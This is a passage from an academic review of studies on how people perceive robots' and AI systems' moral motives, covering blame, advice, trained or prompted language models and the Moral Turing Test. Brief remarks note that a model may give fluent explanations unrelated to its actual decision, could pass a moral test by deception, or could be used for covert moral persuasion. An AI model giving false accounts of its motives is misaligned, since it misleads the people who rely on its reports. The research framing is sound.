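Readers' blame followed much the same pattern for the humanoid robot as for the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that the mechanical drawing made people think of robots as more rational, more utilitarian and less prone to guilt. This hypothesis concerns perceived motive, but they asked readers about blame, trust and intelligence, not about what the robot wanted.

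The effect of appearance is also fragile. The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not reproduce it. In the third, the difference between the patterns for the human and the mechanical robot was not statistically significant. Even in the first, a direct comparison of the two robots was inconclusive, and the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the story said the agent would direct the train "toward the single miner".

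Better evidence supports the idea that people expect robots to intervene. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States, with robots receiving more blame for failing to intervene. But wanting a robot to intervene is different from wanting it to save as many people as possible.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in which a robot had to rescue somebody, so doing nothing was not an option. People judged the robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it made the utilitarian choice and rescued two people who were to blame for the accident.

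Blame may reveal even less about perceived motives when the agent is a machine. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analysed the answers of 625 people who read nine stories about Alice, described as either a human or a machine. They rated how harmful, intentional and wrong her actions were. The researchers fitted the formula

wrongness = constant + *b*₁ × harm + *b*₂ × intention + *b*₃ × harm × intention.

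| Coefficient | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (*b*₁) | 0.204 | 0.334 |
| Intention (*b*₂) | 0.372 | 0.216 |
| Harm × intention (*b*₃) | 0.226 | 0.158 |

People gave more weight to harm and less to intention when they judged machines than when they judged humans. Harm and intention each range from 0 to 1. If an act was completely unintended, raising its harm from 0 to 1 added 0.33 to how wrong people judged it to be when a machine did it, and 0.20 when a human did. If an act was harmless, raising its intention from 0 to 1 added 0.22 for a machine and 0.37 for a human. People's judgements of machines became more like their judgements of humans when they thought a machine was better able to plan and act, but not when they thought it was better able to feel.

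Zhang and colleagues say that people judge machines by a utilitarian philosophy. This describes the standard people apply to machines, not the motive they see in them. Someone can judge a machine purely by its results without thinking it cares about results.

### Whom people trust for advice

A robot that gives advice shows which outcome it favours but leaves the decision to someone else. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, changed the mine story so that a repairman asks an assistant, either a human or a robot, whether to switch the train. They recruited 555 people and analysed the answers of roughly 300. The table shows average ratings of blame (0 to 10) and trust (0 to 7). Moral trust covers being ethical and sincere, while capacity trust covers being reliable and capable.

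| | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for advising the switch | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Blame for advising against it | 3.39 | 5.26 |
| Moral trust, both kinds of advice | 4.55 | 3.66 |
| Capacity trust after advising the switch | 4.66 | 5.15 |
| Capacity trust after advising against it | 4.19 | 3.86 |

Readers trusted both assistants more when they recommended sacrificing the one miner. They considered the robot that did so more capable than the human, but had less moral trust in robots overall. Moral trust is the experiment's closest measure of perceived motives, so this result suggests that readers could approve of a robot's advice without being convinced of its good intentions.

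Among those who read about the robot, 38.9% rejected the idea that a robot could be to blame, and Starr and colleagues excluded them from these results. These readers may also have thought that a robot has no motives of its own. Excluding them makes it easier to compare blame for the two assistants, but probably overstates how readily people treat a robot as a moral agent.

Later research was less favourable to utilitarian advisers. Myers and Everett reported in 2025 that people distrust advisers who give utilitarian advice, and that they expect artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. The choice of dilemma may be one reason for the difference. In the mine dilemma, the lone miner's death is a side effect, so Starr and colleagues did not test whether readers would trust a robot that recommended using someone as a means.

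### Sacrificing one person and helping strangers

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) distinguish two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm means harming some people to bring about a greater good, as in pushing the man off the footbridge. Impartial beneficence means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, with no special concern for oneself, family or friends. HERA's utilitarian principle covers both, because it adds up the consequences regardless of who is related to whom or how the good came about.

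In four studies with 2,086 participants, Everett and colleagues compared impressions of human characters who did or did not make these utilitarian choices. Participants consistently saw those who refused to sacrifice anyone as more moral and trustworthy than those who accepted the sacrifice, and entrusted them with more money. The researchers argue that this preference is sensible, since someone who will harm one person for the greater good might one day harm you.

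People had more mixed impressions of impartial helpers. In the first study, 192 people read about one of two women. One had to choose between spending a weekend with her lonely mother and rebuilding houses for flooded families. The other had won $2,000 and could either pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. The table shows average ratings across both stories, on a scale from 1 to 7.

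| Rating | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 |
| Good as a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good as a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |
| Altruistic, empathic motives | 5.53 | 5.49 |
| Strategic, reasoned motives | 3.18 | 4.81 |

Readers thought the impartial helper was just as moral and altruistic as the one who put her family first. They also thought she was much more strategic, by 0.91 standard deviations. So people can see both altruism and calculation in the same act, and an identification test that allows only one answer would not detect this.

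A high rating for "strategic" does not necessarily mean that readers thought the impartial helper was selfish. The item combined "strategic" with "reasoned", and she justified her choice by the happiness it would bring to more people, while the other helper spoke of her duties. Readers may have given her a high rating simply because she had reasoned about numbers. The Shield Raid players likewise rated the agent that maximised the total as less social than the equal sharer, but nobody asked them whether it seemed calculating.

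If people judge robots as they judge humans, their impression of a utilitarian robot will depend on what they see it do. They may consider it untrustworthy if they see it push a man off a bridge, but moral and cold if they see it send money to strangers, even though it follows the same encoded principle in both cases. However, Everett and colleagues studied only human characters, and people may be less likely to expect loyalty from a robot that has no family or friends.

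### Machines without ulterior motives

People also suspect machines of self-interest less than they suspect humans. In one experiment from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), 299 people read about a bank that assigned either an AI system or one of its executives to check whether its business was ethical. They rated the agent's ulterior motives at 3.02 out of 7 for the AI and 4.36 for the executive. They also rated the AI better overall, at 5.24 compared with 4.21.

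The readers had good reason to suspect the executive. The story said the company paid its executives according to its profits, so only the human could lose money by enforcing the rules. The difference therefore doesn't show that people would find an AI less self-interested when neither agent has anything to gain. Readers still thought the AI had some ulterior motives, since its rating was well above the minimum of 1.

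The AI in these stories also made no utilitarian choice. It enforced rules that other people had already agreed on. Nyilasy and colleagues chose this task because earlier research had found that people resist letting AI make moral decisions. A machine's lack of a selfish motive doesn't settle what motive, if any, people think it has. They may see it as impartial, or as a tool that serves whoever owns it. Readers may have seen a robot as its owner's tool when it offered them a suspiciously cheap car.

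People will suspect an AI of ulterior motives if its past conduct gives them a reason, though less than they suspect a human with the same record. In a further experiment with 601 people, Nyilasy and colleagues told some readers that the agent had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. The AI's rating for ulterior motives was 4.84 among these readers, compared with 2.89 among those who were not told this. The information also made readers more suspicious of the executive, and the size of the increase did not differ significantly from the AI's. The executive's rating was still higher, at 5.34.

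## Language models given moral motives

The AI system in the bank story was imaginary, like most machines in written dilemmas. But a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can take part in an experiment and explain its choices fluently. Researchers give a model a motive mainly by describing the motive in an instruction or by training the model with a reward. They have then mostly checked the model's choices themselves, and experiments in which other people try to identify the motive are hard to find.

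### Motives given as instructions

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, which character to play in each game. They wrote three descriptions for each of four roles and three neutral ones for comparison. They also varied details such as capital letters and the order of the options, which can affect a model's answers. This produced 450 characters, which they tested repeatedly on three 2023 releases of the model.

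Each character played the dictator game, deciding how much of $4 to give away. It also played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for one round.

| Player | Partner | Player gets | Partner gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| cooperates | defects | $0 | $7 | $7 |
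| defects | cooperates | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| defects | defects | $3 | $3 | $6 |

The player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, so an egoist playing a single round defects. Cooperating always raises both the partner's payoff and the total, so an altruist and a utilitarian both cooperate. An observer could not tell the altruist from the utilitarian, no matter how many rounds they played.

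The next table shows how the characters behaved on average.

| Role | Example of a description | Share of money given away | Share of rounds in which it cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | "selfless philanthropist" | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | "diplomatic negotiator" | 38% | 62% |
| Neutral | "helpful assistant" | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | "cunning strategist" | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | "ruthless equities trader" | 3% | 34% |

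The order is roughly what the descriptions suggest, but the altruists were not very altruistic. A strict altruist would give away all $4, but at least half of the altruistic characters' gifts were exactly $2, which is what the equal sharer in Shield Raid would give. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they gave every character, including the philanthropists, the goal of earning money for itself. Phelps and Russell kept this line so that only the role would vary, but it gave the altruists two conflicting motives.

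The descriptions of cooperative characters come closest to utilitarianism, because they mention the best outcome for everyone and the greater good. Altruistic characters did not give significantly more than cooperative ones in any of the three releases, so an observer could hardly have told the two groups apart by their gifts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Phelps and Russell expected altruists to keep cooperating even with a partner that exploited them. Only altruists in the newest release did so, cooperating at least 75% of the time with every type of partner. In the two older releases, altruists cooperated less with partners that defected.

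The selfish characters cooperated more than the researchers had predicted, but cooperating is sometimes consistent with the instruction to be selfish. Some partners played tit for tat, copying the character's previous move. Against a tit-for-tat partner that starts by cooperating, a character earns $22 over six rounds by always defecting, $30 by always cooperating, and a maximum of $32 by cooperating five times and defecting in the last round. An egoist who recognised the pattern would therefore look cooperative for most of the game. In one release, selfish characters cooperated more with tit-for-tat partners than with unconditional cooperators. But in both older releases, they also cooperated more with unconditional cooperators than with unconditional defectors, although defecting pays more against either.

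Character descriptions are also an imprecise way to encode a motive. One altruistic character was an environmentalist committed to protecting the planet, which is no obvious reason to give money to another player. Phelps and Russell describe an earlier experiment in which John Horton gave GPT-3 more exact instructions, such as "You only care about the total payoff of both players". Other instructions told it to care only about fairness or only about its own payoff, which are the motives of the other two Shield Raid agents. Newer versions of GPT-3 made the expected choices, but the instructions had no effect on older ones.

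### Motives trained with rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train motives into Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, as it repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows three of the rewards they used.

| Encoded motive | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | the model's own points |
| Utilitarian | both players' points added together |
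| Rule-based | a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round |

The rule-based reward does not require kindness, because a model avoids the penalty whether it always cooperates or defects only against defectors. The utilitarian and rule-based models should therefore behave alike with a partner that always cooperates. They can differ only after the partner defects, when the utilitarian model should still cooperate and the rule-based model may cooperate or defect.

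The models learned strategies that suited their rewards. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to play selfishly and then switched it to a moral reward, which made it unlearn the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games.

However, the model with the utilitarian reward also cooperated in a game where cooperating lowers the total. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to compare totals, since cooperating always increases that reward in the prisoner's dilemma. This is a problem for any identification test that uses trained models. An observer who watched both games and called the model a habitual cooperator would be describing it well, but a researcher scoring the answer against the reward would mark it wrong.

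*MoralReason* (2025) criticises this work for its limited generalisation and for ignoring the reasoning behind a choice. It trains the model's reasoning as well as its choices, then tests the model on unfamiliar dilemmas. After training on rule-based ethics, a model's score for agreement with that theory rose from 0.21 to 0.66. It scored 0.27 for utilitarianism and 0.08 for virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. The three scores add up to 1, so about a third still went to the two theories it was not trained on. Training on virtue ethics was less successful.

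What a model learns can also depend on the choice of game. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated settings. The reduction occurred only with repeated public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared fund, and not with two-player games of reciprocity.

Researchers can also train a model on examples of the right choice. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best moves for two kinds of player and trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to copy them. One player is purely self-interested. The other, which economists call *homo moralis*, also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. That motive is closer to Kant's ethics than to altruism, but in many games it produces the same cooperative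 moves as altruism.

Without special training, language models may not act morally just because they are placed in a moral setting. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played repeated games in which ethical norms conflicted with their own gain. Even though the moral context was explicit, they often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so reduced their payoffs.

In all this work, researchers compared a model's behaviour with the motive they had tried to encode. That comparison doesn't show what motive an observer would perceive.

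### Conversations with a utilitarian model

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to testing perception, because people talked with models that had different moral principles. They programmed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another from utilitarian principles, and confirmed that each answered as intended. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two models, with about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. They also answered the same dilemmas alone a week before and two weeks after.

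The researchers wanted to know whether the conversations changed people's own moral leanings. Someone who accepts harming one person to save several may care about the total benefit or may just not mind causing harm. To separate these explanations, half the dilemmas involved harm that did more good than bad (a beneficial sacrifice), and the other half involved harm that did not (a wasteful sacrifice). The method, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013, calculates two inclinations:

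utilitarian inclination *U* = (share of wasteful sacrifices rejected) − (share of beneficial sacrifices rejected)

rule-based inclination *D* = (share of beneficial sacrifices rejected) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose two people each reject five of the ten beneficial sacrifices. The first also rejects nine of the ten wasteful ones, so *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The second rejects five of the wasteful ones, so *U* is 0 and *D* is 0.5. Both give equally many utilitarian answers to the beneficial cases, but only the first person's answers depend on the consequences. Researchers could use the same calculation to check the motive of an artificial agent.

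The table shows the average inclinations in the first experiment. The scores appear to be standardised, so 0 is about average and a difference of 1 is one standard deviation.

| Model's principles | Participants' inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
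| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model moved people towards its own principles, and much of the change remained two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. Some may also have remembered their previous answers, since the dilemmas were the same. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, which included a group that talked to no model, each model again moved people towards its own principles.

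The main results concern participants' own judgements, not whether they could name the model's principle. People can adopt an argument without recognising the theory behind it. Lyu and colleagues warn that such models could be used for covert "moral engineering", but how covert it would be depends partly on whether users notice the principle. Asking participants to name the principle would have been a good test of recognition, because 20 conversations gave them far more evidence than Headleand's viewers got from a short video.

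The researchers also suggest that people may be open to a language model's arguments because they don't suspect it of a hidden agenda. If so, people may be less inclined to look for a motive behind what it says. The experiments did not measure such suspicions.

People could also try to identify a model's principle from its choices, without hearing its arguments, if the dilemmas offered more options. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 simulated dilemmas for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can switch it to a track where it will kill three, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. A utilitarian agent pushes the bystander. An agent that wants fewer deaths but refuses to harm anyone directly uses the switch, and one that refuses to cause any death does nothing.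 A single choice could distinguish these three principles. Rosen and colleagues use the dilemmas to score how well agents follow a ranked list of norms, and do not ask people to guess the list.

### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which limits the conversation in Turing's imitation game to morality. The machine passes if the questioner can't tell its answers from a person's.

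A Moral Turing Test based on conversation favours a machine that talks well about morality over one that acts well. Allen and his co-authors suggested instead that judges read descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with identifying details removed. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* also considers action, and describes an agent in a simple grid world that learns to balance profit against fair dealing.

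Another objection is that the test rewards imitation. A machine could pass by copying human prejudices, or fail because it behaved noticeably better than people. Allen and his co-authors therefore proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide whether the machine or the human is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

Critics reply that a machine could still pass the test through deception or poor reasoning. They prefer to verify how it reaches its decisions, which requires designing it so that people can inspect the process. The test also has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

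In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions with written answers instead of conversations. They analysed the responses of 286 US adults, who read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a group of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

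The participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. Only seven guessed that some came from a non-human source. Over the ten pairs, they chose GPT-4's passage as more intelligent about three more times, on average, than they chose the student's. The difference was about 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue, with no difference for compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version, though its lead was modest on the more moral qualities.

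The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so GPT-4 failed the original version. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 82% across the ten pairs.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages because they were better than the students'. Style is another likely explanation. When asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 to write like a student; doing so would probably have made its passages harder to detect.

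Neither part of the experiment shows what motive participants perceived. Participants who correctly answered "computer" identified the source, but a computer can follow any of the motives in this field. When they rated one passage as more virtuous, they were judging its quality, and they might rate an altruist's answer and a utilitarian's the same. The researchers also had not built a particular motive into GPT-4, so they had no correct answer for scoring guesses about its motive.

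The passages themselves would not have helped much. GPT-4's answer about the robbery contains both a reason based on rules, the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and a reason based on consequences, that the robbery feeds a cycle of addiction and harm. Even a philosopher could not tell from the answer which principle, if either, determined the verdict. A selfish agent could also have written it, since condemning somebody else's robbery requires no sacrifice.

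### Stated reasons as evidence

In one experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi, a model trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy. But they found both lacking because neither justified its judgements, and they were hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

A justification is good evidence of a motive only if the stated reason produced the choice, as it does when IMMANUEL reports the principle its program applied. A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not describe how it reached its decision. Phelps and Russell asked some of their characters to explain each move, but analysed only the moves.

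Readers may also find a model's explanation convincing because of its style. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how emotional language, personal opinions and a confident tone lead people to see a model as more human, especially when it gives moral advice. A model could use all three while giving a false account of its motive.

Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the scene and seeing whether the next choice fits it. Suppose a character in the dictator game gives away $2 of its $4 and says it wants the largest total for both players. A researcher could then vary the price of giving, as Andreoni and Miller did. If the character gives away half its money at every price, it is following a different rule.

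The model that Tennant and colleagues trained with the utilitarian reward would fail a similar test if it explained its cooperation as concern for the total payoff. That explanation would fit every cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma. An observer would have reason to doubt it only after seeing the model cooperate in the game where cooperating reduces the total.
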